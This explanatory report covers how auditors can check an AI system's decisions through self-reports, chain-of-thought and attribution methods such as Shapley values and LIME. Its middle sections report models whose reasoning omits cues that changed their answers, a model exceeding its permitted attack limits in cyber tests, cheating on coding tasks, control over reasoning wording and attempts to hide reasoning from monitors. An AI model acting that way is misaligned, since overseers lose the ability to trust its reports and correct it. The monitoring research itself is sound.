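Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a report counts as introspection only if it depends on internal states that the input doesn't reveal and the model also forms a representation of those states. They credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing from the input, but note that the reports may still reflect stored self-knowledge. Their own experiments weaken two other lines of evidence. In earlier work, models had predicted labels that researchers derived from the models' activations, but simple classifiers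 with access only to the input did about as well. Models had also detected when researchers tampered with their activations, but four open models frequently reported tampering when researchers had only given them an unusual prompt.

Other results suggest that reports can be somewhat connected to the decision. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who made a model seek risks by training only a steering vector, a list of numbers added to its activations. The model could still describe its new tendency. Training a single vector leaves less room to create a separate self-description, although the vector could still affect the choices and the description independently.

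To look for the connection directly, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but only one reported accurately. For every model, they estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to its choices and to its reports. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. They then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate reporters to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

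This is good evidence that accurate reports can share machinery with the decisions they describe. It doesn't give auditors a test for a single model, because the two groups overlapped, and the researchers don't regard low similarity as strong evidence that a report is false.

Developers might train models so that their reports depend on their internal signals. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal signals during training, so that a correct report has to follow the altered signal. Reports improved, including on unfamiliar data and at new positions in the text, but the improvement did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) has a similar aim and examines whether a model can learn to describe its own internal mechanisms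 better than another model can.

For now, a reported weight is best treated as a hypothesis. If a system reports that it hardly considers noise, the auditor can test that report on a few dozen pairs of flats that differ mainly in noise. This is far less work than estimating the weights without a report. But the auditor can't use this method for considerations they can't vary, which is where a trustworthy report would be most useful.

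### What reasoning text leaves out

The models in these experiments mostly answered with a letter or a set of numbers. Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer. A model choosing a flat, for example, might compare the rents, note that the landlord and the former tenant disagree, and settle on flat B. The chain of thought has one advantage over a report requested in a separate conversation, because the model can draw on it when producing the answer. But it may still leave out something that influenced the choice.

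Researchers check for such omissions with a hint test. They put the same question to a model many times, with and without a cue that shouldn't matter. If the cue changes the answers, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose a system picks flat B in 40 runs out of 100, and in 70 out of 100 after the tenant adds that a colleague likes flat B. The remark has changed at least 30 decisions. If only 10 of the 70 chains of thought mention the colleague, then at least 20 of the changed decisions came with reasoning that omitted a cause. The auditor can't tell which 20, because some of the 60 runs that don't mention the colleague would have ended in flat B anyway.

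*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer always came first, and the models then favoured the first option in new questions. In later tests, including those by Yanda Chen and colleagues in 2025, models used hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with Macbeth and Thor tested whether a model can report a factor when asked, while hint tests check whether it mentions the factor unprompted. A model could do well on one and badly on the other. Hint tests also cover only the cues researchers think to insert, so a good result doesn't guarantee that the reasoning includes everything else that mattered.

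### Newer models can be harder to read

More recent work often measures monitorability, which is how well a second system can tell what a model did and why from its chain of thought. OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

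OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. Some are hint tests, in which the monitor has to judge whether an inserted cue influenced the answer. In others, it has to identify the steps Astra took or predict a property of the result, such as whether Astra cheated on a coding task. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

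Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because it wrote shorter chains of thought, sometimes empty ones. The gap narrowed when the two models' reasoning was equally long, but it didn't close everywhere. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers to those questions acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so an auditor should read the answer as well as the reasoning. Even so, a monitor that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

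A system can also mention a consideration in its reasoning without giving it much weight in its decision. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges with limits on what it was allowed to attack. In a group of runs especially likely to tempt it to exceed those limits, Astra considered them in every chain of thought but often exceeded them anyway. An auditor who counted mentions of the limits would have concluded that they mattered a great deal to Astra's decisions.

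OpenAI also measured how well its models can follow instructions about how to word their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. A model that can do this might also be able to shape its reasoning to mislead a reader. For chains of thought of roughly a thousand tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. These figures show what the models can do when asked, not what they usually do. OpenAI stresses that its most worrying findings come largely from tests that told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra followed safety restrictions more often than its predecessor did.

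Outside auditors often have less to read than OpenAI's monitor had. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), as of May 2026 OpenAI gave users summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the text itself, while Anthropic's default varied by model and omitted the reasoning for some. A summary can leave out a passing reference to the colleague that the original contained.

### How training can spoil the evidence

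Training can make reasoning text less informative even if nobody intends it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Suppose the grader reads the reasoning about flats and lowers the score whenever it mentions the colleague. The model can then score well either by disregarding the colleague or by following the colleague's taste without mentioning it. The grader can't tell these apart, so training may reinforce either. If it reinforces the second, the reasoning will look more impartial but the choices will stay the same.

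Plunkett and colleagues report that, for this reason, researchers widely consider it unsafe to train the most advanced models directly on their chains of thought. The usual precaution is to hide the reasoning from graders, so that only the answer or actions affect the score. An auditor who relies on reasoning text should ask whether the developer did this, because the text won't show it.

The precaution may not be enough. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's reasoning came under no significant direct pressure from graders, yet Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and the company is still investigating why. Graders could also put pressure on the reasoning indirectly, because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer. A model that learns to leave something out of its answers may start leaving it out of its reasoning too. *Monitorability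 Is Trainable* (2026) cites a study whose title reports that models trained on outputs alone learn to obscure their reasoning, and that this generalizes to new tasks.

Training on correct reports carries less of this risk. In the second experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, the models learned from examples that gave each agent's true weights as the answer, so the training did not favour flattering but false reports. The researchers suggest that such training could also make chains of thought more faithful, but they did not test this. This training requires someone to know the right answer, which for native preferences means estimating the revealed weights first.

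### Tasks that need the reasoning

Reasoning text is more reliable when a model can't do the task without it. A model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so in a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. It can't easily leave out the results it needs, though it can still act on a preference without mentioning it.

OpenAI tested whether models can hide reasoning inside unrelated text by giving them a programming job and a secret mathematics problem to solve alongside it. Astra normally needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve these problems. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved them without a monitor detecting it. The monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, which made detection easier than it usually is for an auditor, but the result suggests that these models can't yet hide long reasoning this way.

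However, the range of tasks that need written reasoning is shrinking. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) gave models more than 30,000 questions and made them answer without a chain of thought. GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person a little over three minutes. The length of task that models could complete at that rate had doubled roughly every year for six years. Their median forecasts were more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, with considerable uncertainty. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that this length may have risen about tenfold with Astra. If the starting point was close to GPT-5.5's three minutes, Astra has already passed the median forecast for 2030.

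Design changes could speed this up. Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so do more computation before producing each token. OpenAI doesn't believe this design explains Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But several experts told Fortune they feared other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts*, 2026).

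A person can choose between two flats on price, light and noise in well under three minutes, and the models that learned Macbeth's preferences made similar choices by answering with a single letter. A system doesn't need to write anything down to trade light against quiet, so the argument from necessity gives little assurance that an auditor will see the part of the decision that expresses its values. It gives more assurance about the fusion of evidence when that is difficult. If the tenant supplied forty contradictory documents about noise, the system would probably have to compare dates and sources in writing, and an auditor could follow how it arrived at an estimate. But as its title states, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). For example, the system could work through all forty documents in writing, reach a fair estimate of the noise, and then pick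 the flat from its favoured letting agency without mentioning the agency.

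## Can an auditor measure what each piece of information contributed?

Suppose a system picks flat B after reading the landlord's description, a former tenant's review and a neighbour's report, and an auditor wants to know how much each source contributed. The auditor can calculate this if the system combines evidence by a known rule, but even then the result depends on the scale of measurement.

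### When the rule is known

Suppose flat B is equally likely to be quiet or noisy, and the former tenant writes that it is quiet. If tenants write this three times as often about quiet flats as about noisy ones, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplies the odds that the flat is quiet by 3. The odds rise from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. The neighbour, who has never spoken to the tenant, also reports that the flat is quiet, and this report is just as reliable. It multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 9 to 1, or 90%.

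The review raised the probability by 25 percentage points and the neighbour's report raised it by 15, although they are equally strong evidence. In the opposite order, the neighbour's report would have added 25 points and the review 15. If their separate influences added up, the probability would have reached 100% instead of 90%, so the missing 10 points look like an interaction.

The interaction disappears if the auditor measures in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The log-odds go from 0 to 1.10 to 2.20, and each report adds 1.10 in either order. Both descriptions are correct, so an auditor who is told that two sources do or don't interact should ask which scale the claim refers to.

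Adding log-odds is correct only if the reports are independent, meaning that once we know whether the flat is quiet, knowing one report doesn't help us predict the other. Suppose the tenant and the neighbour both copied a post on a local forum. The second copy adds no evidence, so the probability should stay at 75%, but a system that adds 1.10 for each report still reaches 90%. With five copies it would reach 99.6%. Each contribution looks reasonable on its own, and the auditor can find the mistake only by learning where the reports came from.

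### How language models weigh conflicting sources

Nobody has written down such a rule for a language model, so researchers have to vary what the model reads and record how its answers change.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested whether models add log-odds when a text and an image disagree. They gave four open models 2,765 questions, each with a passage and an image that supported different answers. A passage might describe a grey sky, for example, while the photograph showed a blue one. The researchers weakened the passages by replacing words at random and weakened the images by blurring them. They measured the log-odds between the two answers when the model had only the question, when it also had the passage or the image, and when it had both. They then fitted this formula:

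log-odds with both = prior + β₁ × text evidence + β₂ × image evidence

The prior is the log-odds from the question alone, and the evidence from each source is how much that source shifts the log-odds when the model sees it without the other. The researchers fitted the weights, β₁ and β₂, on cases with at most one degraded source. In new cases with both sources degraded, the formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation, depending on the model. Adding an interaction term improved this by at most 0.1 percentage points. So in this experiment, the influence of the passage, measured in log-odds, hardly depended on what the image showed.

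The formula separates the strength of evidence from the weight the model gives it. With clear inputs, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence. Qwen3.5 gave text 0.56 to 0.68 times as much weight as images, but its answers still leaned towards the text on one of the three sets of questions. An auditor who looked only at those answers would have wrongly concluded that the model gives more weight to text.

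This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. *Words or Vision* (2025) reported that models often followed text even when it was wrong, and called this "blind faith in text". *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) found the opposite tendency in several models, which couldn't report a caption faithfully when the image contradicted it. According to *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models stop correcting a false count in the prompt as the number of objects in the image rises. They may give images less weight in such cases, or a crowded image may just provide weaker evidence about the count.

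However, Barua and colleagues' weights only compare a source's effect in combination with its effect alone. A weight of 1 means that the source shifts the log-odds equally in both cases. If a model overreacts to confident prose in both cases, the formula counts the prose as strong evidence with a normal weight, and the auditor sees nothing wrong.

The models also had only one text and one image to combine. With several texts, the problem of copying returns, and language models handle it badly. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the headquarters of an invented organisation. They attributed the tables to different invented sources and measured how the answer probabilities shifted. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social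 media users.

Repetition reversed this order. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and a government agency's table once, all the models favoured the social media version, with an average shift of 30 points. The shift was 34 points when the two copies came from different users. But when the researchers named both users above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's version. Repeating the table thus affected the models much more than naming a second user as its source. Instructing the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order.

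These tests used invented sources and made the models choose without writing out any reasoning, so the effect may be larger or smaller in ordinary use. Asking the models about their sources could not have reliably replaced the tests. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model that significantly favoured one kind of source in its answers named the other kind as more credible when asked directly.

The weight a model gives a source can also depend on the topic. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on matched pairs of texts that differed only in the source label. The models chose papers attributed to the New England Journal of Medicine in 96% of comparisons about health and medicine, but in 19% of those about computer vision. This interaction between source and topic is quite sensible, but a single figure for the weight the models give the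 journal would hide it.

Khan and colleagues also used real news articles about 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models selected, especially with larger models. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes increased the bias. The order of documents may matter too. *MillStone* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Su and colleagues in which larger models gave more weight to evidence that came later.

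### When a text contradicts what the model knows

A language model also has information it learned in training. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) studied conflicts between this knowledge and text supplied with the question. They tested six models on 3,629 questions about news events, and wrote a true passage, a false passage and an uninformative one for each question.

One prompt told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed. Another told them to check whether the passage was trustworthy, but also to base their answer primarily on it. The second prompt made all five models adopt the false answer more often for events from before their training ended. The rate rose from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini, both OpenAI models from 2025. Most of the newly adopted false answers replaced correct ones.

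The instruction to put the passage first contributed more to this than the instruction to check it. In a further test on 902 questions about later events, telling the models to prefer the passage, without asking them to check it, led all five models that Lai and Huang compared to adopt more false answers. A different prompt, which warned that the passage might be misleading and told the models to give priority to their own knowledge, recovered between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced. A language model wrote the passages and judged the answers, and the prompts differed in several ways at once, so how much each instruction contributed is uncertain. Still, the weight a model gives to a text clearly depends on the prompt, as do exchange rates between goods.

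The auditor also cannot assume that a model uses all the information it can find. *MWE-ECL* (2026) tested models on phrases with a literal and a figurative reading, where a clue elsewhere in a long text indicated which one was right. DeepSeek V4 Pro could retrieve the clue 98.9% of the time, but when the clue contradicted the model's default reading, the model followed it only 80.6% of the time. Similarly, if a system can quote the tenant's complaint about noise, it had access to the complaint, but the complaint may not have affected its choice.

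An auditor who knows how much a source contributed still has to judge whether the system should have relied on it that much. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) applies Bayes' rule to conflicts between a supplied text and a model's knowledge. The log-odds that the text is right and the model wrong are the sum of a prior, which reflects how often each is right in such conflicts, and any evidence that distinguishes the two sources in the case at hand. A fixed policy doesn't adjust for the prior. For example, a system that always follows the text, and gets one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong answer, averages 0.8 points where 90% of texts are right and −0.2 points where 40% are.

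Pham Van and Tran tested thirteen methods for handling such conflicts, and none did well with both right and wrong texts. One of them, AdaCAD, gives a text more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. Its average weight on wrong texts was 0.375 when the model knew the right answer and 0.367 when it didn't, so the size of the disagreement was almost no help in telling which side was right. In the housing association's case, an auditor therefore can't approve how much a system relies on landlords without finding out how often landlords in that city tell the truth.

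### Removing one piece of information

The simplest general way to measure a contribution is to remove the piece of information and see how much the output changes. This works with any system the auditor can query, but it gives odd results when sources overlap.

Together, the two independent reports that flat B is quiet raised the probability from 50% to 90%. Removing either one lowers it to 75%, so each gets a score of 15 points. If both reports are instead copies of the same post, and the system correctly treats them as one, together they raise the probability from 50% to 75%. Removing either copy leaves it at 75%, so each gets a score of zero. An auditor who trusted these zero scores would wrongly conclude that neither report mattered.

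The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by considering every order in which the inputs could arrive. An input's score is the average change in output when it joins the inputs already present. In one order the tenant's review adds 25 points, and in the other it adds 15, so it gets 20 points, as does the neighbour's report. The two copies get 12.5 each. The scores now add up to the full change in both cases. For n inputs, the formula is:

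score of input i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. v(S) is the output when the system has only the inputs in S, and the fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. The number of groups doubles with each input added and passes a billion at 30 inputs, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample. The best-known version is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017.

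Most models need a value for every input, so the auditor must choose substitute values, known as the baseline, for any that are missing. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) describes two common choices. The observational approach averages the output over cases where the remaining inputs have similar values. The interventional approach holds the remaining inputs fixed and fills in the missing ones without regard to the remaining inputs' values.

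The choice of approach can change the score each piece of information gets. Suppose a system rates flats only on how quiet they are, in a city where cheap flats are mostly noisy. Under the observational approach, a low rent gets a negative score, because learning that a flat is cheap lowers the expected rating. Under the interventional approach, rent gets zero. An auditor who wants to know what the system uses needs the interventional score, but calculating it may involve combinations that hardly ever occur, such as very cheap flats on silent streets.

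Bordt and von Luxburg prove that interventional Shapley values exactly recover a model's separate effects when the model has no interactions. The hand-written flat rule has none, so if the average flat gets a mark of 6 for light, flat A's mark of 9 contributes 4 × (9 − 6) = 12 points. When a model does have interactions, the Shapley value divides them among the inputs involved, and the auditor can't tell from these values that the interactions exist.

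A small example shows what this loses. Let x₁ be 1 if the tenant reports that the flat is quiet and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be the same for the neighbour's report. One system multiplies the two numbers, so it accepts that the flat is quiet only if both people say so. A second system averages them. The baseline is 0 for both inputs.

| | x₁ × x₂ | (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output when neither reports quiet | 0 | 0 |
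| Output when only one reports quiet | 0 | 1/2 |
| Output when both report quiet | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley score of each report when both report quiet | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the multiplying system, whichever report arrives first adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each contributes 1/2 on average. In the averaging system, each adds 1/2 in either order. The auditor therefore sees the same scores and outputs for both systems. If the neighbour then withdraws her report, the output falls to 0 in the first system and to 1/2 in the second, and the auditor could not have predicted this difference from the scores. Scores for pairs and larger groups of inputs can distinguish the systems, but they take more work to compute.

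### LIME and Integrated Gradients

LIME, one of two other widely used methods, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the scores. They describe how the model behaves on inputs close to the original, and an auditor can calculate them with only black-box access.

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, such as an input with every value at zero, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. Along the way, it averages the gradient, which is how steeply the output changes with each input value. Each value's score is its average gradient multiplied by its difference from the baseline. The method usually requires white-box access, because the auditor needs the model's gradients. Researchers can also attribute the output to components inside the network instead of its inputs.

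If x₁ and x₂ can take any value between 0 and 1, Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as the Shapley value in the example above. For the multiplying system, the slope in x₁ equals x₂, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the line and averages 1/2. Fitting a linear formula to each system very close to the point where both inputs are 1 would distinguish them, because the coefficients would be about 1 for the multiplying system and 1/2 for the averaging one.

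### Why the scores can mislead about nearby cases

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem goes well beyond small examples. Its theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients both do. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output at the baseline. Linearity requires that, if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, every input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

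Even when scores meet these reasonable-sounding requirements, an auditor can learn little from them about what happens if an input changes slightly. Suppose a system rates flats by light alone, and the baseline is a mark of 0. In one version, the rating climbs steadily from 50 at a mark of 0 to 60 at a mark of 9. In another, it climbs from 50 at a mark of 0 to 70 at a mark of 7, then falls to 60 at a mark of 9, perhaps because very bright flats overheat in summer. For a flat with a mark of 9, completeness requires a score of 60 − 50 = 10 for light in both versions. Yet a little more light would raise the rating in the first version and lower it in the second.

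The theorem generalises this. An auditor might want to distinguish any two kinds of behaviour near a case, such as a rating that rises with light and one that falls, or one that responds to light and one that doesn't. For each kind, the proof constructs a model that behaves that way near the case and has any chosen score for light. It does so by changing the model's output somewhere between the case and the baseline, which alters the score but not the behaviour near the case. Models of both kinds can therefore have the same score. A test that uses only the score gives the same result for both, so it can't be guaranteed to distinguish them better than a coin flip would.

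The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to contain these constructions. These include neural networks of moderate size but not linear models, for which the scores are reliable. The theorem also assumes that the input varies continuously, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the same argument works for inputs with more than a few possible values. A document's presence or absence has only two possible values, but the multiplying and averaging systems show that scores can hide a difference there too.

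This is a worst-case result. A score guarantees nothing without further knowledge of the model, but scores may be more reliable for the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained networks on eight standard datasets, five of them tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three of them collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and tested two questions on 20 examples: whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was especially sensitive to the feature. They found the true answers by changing the feature in small steps, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and running the network each time.

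SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because both questions concern how the model behaves near a given input. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. The networks were small and each image feature was a single pixel, so the results can't be used to estimate an error rate for language models. But they show that the failures occur in ordinary trained networks as well as specially constructed ones.

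Misreading a score can have practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival outcome. But a rule can score zero and still have an effect. If the flat rating had risen with light and then returned to 50 at a mark of 9, light would have scored zero even though it affected the rating of every flat with a mark in between.

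In SHAP's defence, it was never meant to predict the effect of small changes. It divides the gap between an output and a baseline among the inputs, and does so exactly as defined. Bordt and von Luxburg show that Shapley values don't depend at all on how the model behaves near a given case. But people often consult such scores to find out what would happen if something were different. The landlord of flat A wants to know whether a lower rent would change the decision, and he can't learn that from his share of the gap between flat A and an average flat.

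### Fixing the question and querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it directly. If the landlord asks how a rent €50 lower would change the result, the auditor can lower the rent by that amount and run the system again. This test requires no baseline and produces no score to misinterpret.

A question about a range of values takes more queries, but the auditor can calculate how many. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. The auditor tries n random values within the range and concludes that the feature matters if any of them produces a large enough change. This test never raises a false alarm. If the output can't change faster than some limit L, the chance of detecting a feature that does matter is at least:

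1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With a range of 5%, an output change of 1% and L = 1, the term in the inner brackets is 0.6, and five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten features with the same limits, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. They call this approach brute force, and note that more efficient methods exist but that nobody has established which questions those methods are guaranteed to work for.

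The limit L is an assumption about the model, and a system with sharp thresholds may violate it. For instance, the letting agency's bonus can switch on abruptly, in a range so narrow that random values miss it.

For a language model, the auditor can often avoid the assumption by testing a specific change. Khan and colleagues did this when they swapped the names of news outlets and left the articles unchanged. Swapping the letting agency's name would likewise measure the name's effect, regardless of how the model computes its answer, but only for the pair of flats and the prompt tested.

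## Can partial views capture every interaction between variables?

An auditor who has swapped the letting agency's name in one pair of flats could also try other names and other pairs, and add plots and scores for rent, light and noise. Each of these is a partial view because it shows the decision through only some of its variables or a summary of them. Whether many partial views can together show the whole decision depends on how the variables interact.

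### One term for every group of variables

A method called functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) splits any function of several inputs into a sum, with one term for each group of inputs:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₙ(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The first term, f₀, is the average output. The main effect of an input, fᵢ, is the average output when the auditor fixes that input and varies the others, minus f₀. The interaction between two inputs, fᵢⱼ, is the average output when the auditor fixes both and varies the rest, minus f₀ and both main effects. For a larger group, the auditor fixes every input in the group, averages over the others, and subtracts f₀ and the terms of all the smaller groups it contains. The order of an interaction is the number of inputs in its group. The sum of all the terms, including the one for all n inputs together, equals the system's output exactly.

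The previous section described two systems that combine a tenant's report and a neighbour's report, where 1 means quiet and 0 means noisy. One multiplies the numbers and the other averages them. If the reports are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the terms are as follows.

| | x₁ × x₂ | (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Main effect of each report | +1/4 if quiet, −1/4 if noisy | +1/4 if quiet, −1/4 if noisy |
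| Interaction | +1/4 if the reports agree, −1/4 if they differ | 0 |

The two systems have identical main effects and differ only in their average output and their interaction. When inputs are independent, the variance of the output is the sum of the variances of its terms. In the multiplying system, the two main effects and the interaction each contribute 1/16 to a total variance of 3/16, so an auditor who knew both main effects perfectly would still miss a third of the variance.

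*shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) measures the interaction of two inputs as the change in output from adding both, minus the changes from adding each alone. A positive result means synergy, as with latitude and longitude, which give an exact location only together. A negative result means redundancy. For example, two copies of the same forum post each raised the probability that a flat is quiet by 25 percentage points, and both together also raised it by 25, so their interaction is 25 − 25 − 25 = −25 points.

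Redundancy can also come from the cases rather than the system. In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) apply the decomposition to correlated inputs, averaging only over cases that share the fixed values. Suppose a system adds two reports, each worth +1 for quiet or −1 for noisy, and the two people always agree. Either report alone reveals whether the output is 2 or −2, so each main effect is 2 or −2. The main effects then add up to 4 or −4, and the interaction term subtracts half of that. Enouen and Liu call an interaction redundant when its term has a negative covariance with the output, as here, and synergistic when the covariance is positive. Because the system only adds, this interaction comes from the correlation between the reports. An auditor told of a strong interaction should ask whether it would persist in a different set of cases.

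### How many terms there are

The number of possible terms grows quickly.

| Inputs | Pairs | Groups of three | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |

A language model can easily have a thousand inputs if each word counts as one. The number of evaluations needed to compute all the terms exactly grows exponentially with the number of inputs, unless the auditor knows something about the system's structure. Muschalik and colleagues stored the outputs for every group of inputs in test problems with up to 16 inputs, which took as many as 65,536 evaluations for a single problem.

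Many of the terms may be zero, but nothing guarantees it. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) examines one prediction of a bicycle rental model with ten inputs. Of the 1,024 groups of inputs, 751 had a non-zero value, which is far too many for anyone to take in.

### A rule that smaller views can't show

The number of groups would matter less if an auditor could work out the large groups from the small ones, but a simple rule shows why the auditor can't.

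Suppose a listing states whether a flat has a lift, whether it has a balcony and whether it allows pets. Each answer is yes half the time, independently of the others. A system outputs 1 if an odd number of the answers are yes and 0 otherwise, a rule called parity.

For flats with a lift, the system outputs 1 when the other two answers are both yes or both no, which happens half the time. For flats without a lift, it outputs 1 when exactly one of the other answers is yes, which also happens half the time. The average output is therefore 1/2 with or without a lift, and the same is true for balconies and pets. The average is still 1/2 when two answers are fixed, because the output then depends on the third, which is equally likely to be yes or no. All six averages for single answers and all twelve for pairs therefore equal 1/2, although the three answers together completely determine the output.

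In the functional ANOVA of this rule, the average output is 1/2 and all the main effects and pairwise interactions are zero. The three-way term is +1/2 or −1/2 and accounts for all the variation. A system that outputs 1 for an even number of yes answers would have the same averages for single answers and pairs, even though the two systems disagree about every flat. With 20 answers instead of three, the average output is 1/2 whenever 19 or fewer of them are fixed.

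Probably no one would want to choose flats by parity, but language contains small versions of parity. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Deleting "never" turns the praise into criticism, so the effect of one word depends on whether another is there.

### What plots and heatmaps show

The partial dependence plot, which Xu and colleagues trace to a 2001 paper by Friedman, is one of the most common ways to show a variable's influence. To make one for light, the auditor takes a collection of listings, sets light to 0 in all of them, runs the system and averages the outputs. The auditor repeats this for each remaining mark up to 10 and draws a curve through the averages. If the inputs are independent, the height of the curve is f₀ plus the main effect of light. A pairwise heatmap varies two variables at once and shows the average output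 as colour, so it also includes their interaction.

Both displays average over the variables they leave out. In the house-price example from the first section, a larger size added 100,000 to the value in a bad location and 200,000 in a good one. If half the houses are in each location, the partial dependence plot for size rises by 150,000, which is wrong for every house. A heatmap of size and location would show all four values correctly. But if the effect of size also depended on the age of the house, the heatmap would average over age.

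A curve can even be flat for a variable with a large effect. Suppose a system adds five points to a bright apartment's score for tenants who work during the day, and subtracts five for tenants who work at night and sleep through the morning. If half the tenants work at night, the plot for light is a horizontal line. A heatmap of light and working hours would show the effect, but only if the auditor thought to draw it. Xu and colleagues note that partial dependence plots are poorly suited to interactions between more than two variables. When the output depends on the parity of three variables, no curve or heatmap shows any effect.

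### What scores for small groups can settle

An auditor could replace averages with scores that credit groups of inputs as well as single inputs. Faith-SHAP, for example, extends the Shapley value by scoring every group up to a chosen size k.

These scores spread larger interactions over the smaller groups. By Enouen and Liu's coefficients, if k is 2, a three-way interaction worth 1 point adds 1/2 to the score of each of the three pairs and subtracts 1/6 from the score of each single input, so the total is still 1 point. Another method, the Shapley-Taylor index, adds 1/3 to each pair and doesn't change the scores of single inputs. An auditor who sees a score of 1/2 for a pair therefore can't tell whether those two inputs interact on their own or only with a third. The auditor also has to know which method produced the score.

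Enouen and Liu consider a class of systems, any of which might be the one under audit. They prove that scores up to order k are enough to settle every hypothesis that separates some systems in the class from others if and only if no system in the class has an interaction of order k + 1 or higher. One such hypothesis might be that more light raises the rating of a particular flat. For ordinary Shapley values, where k is 1, the condition is that no system in the class has any interactions.

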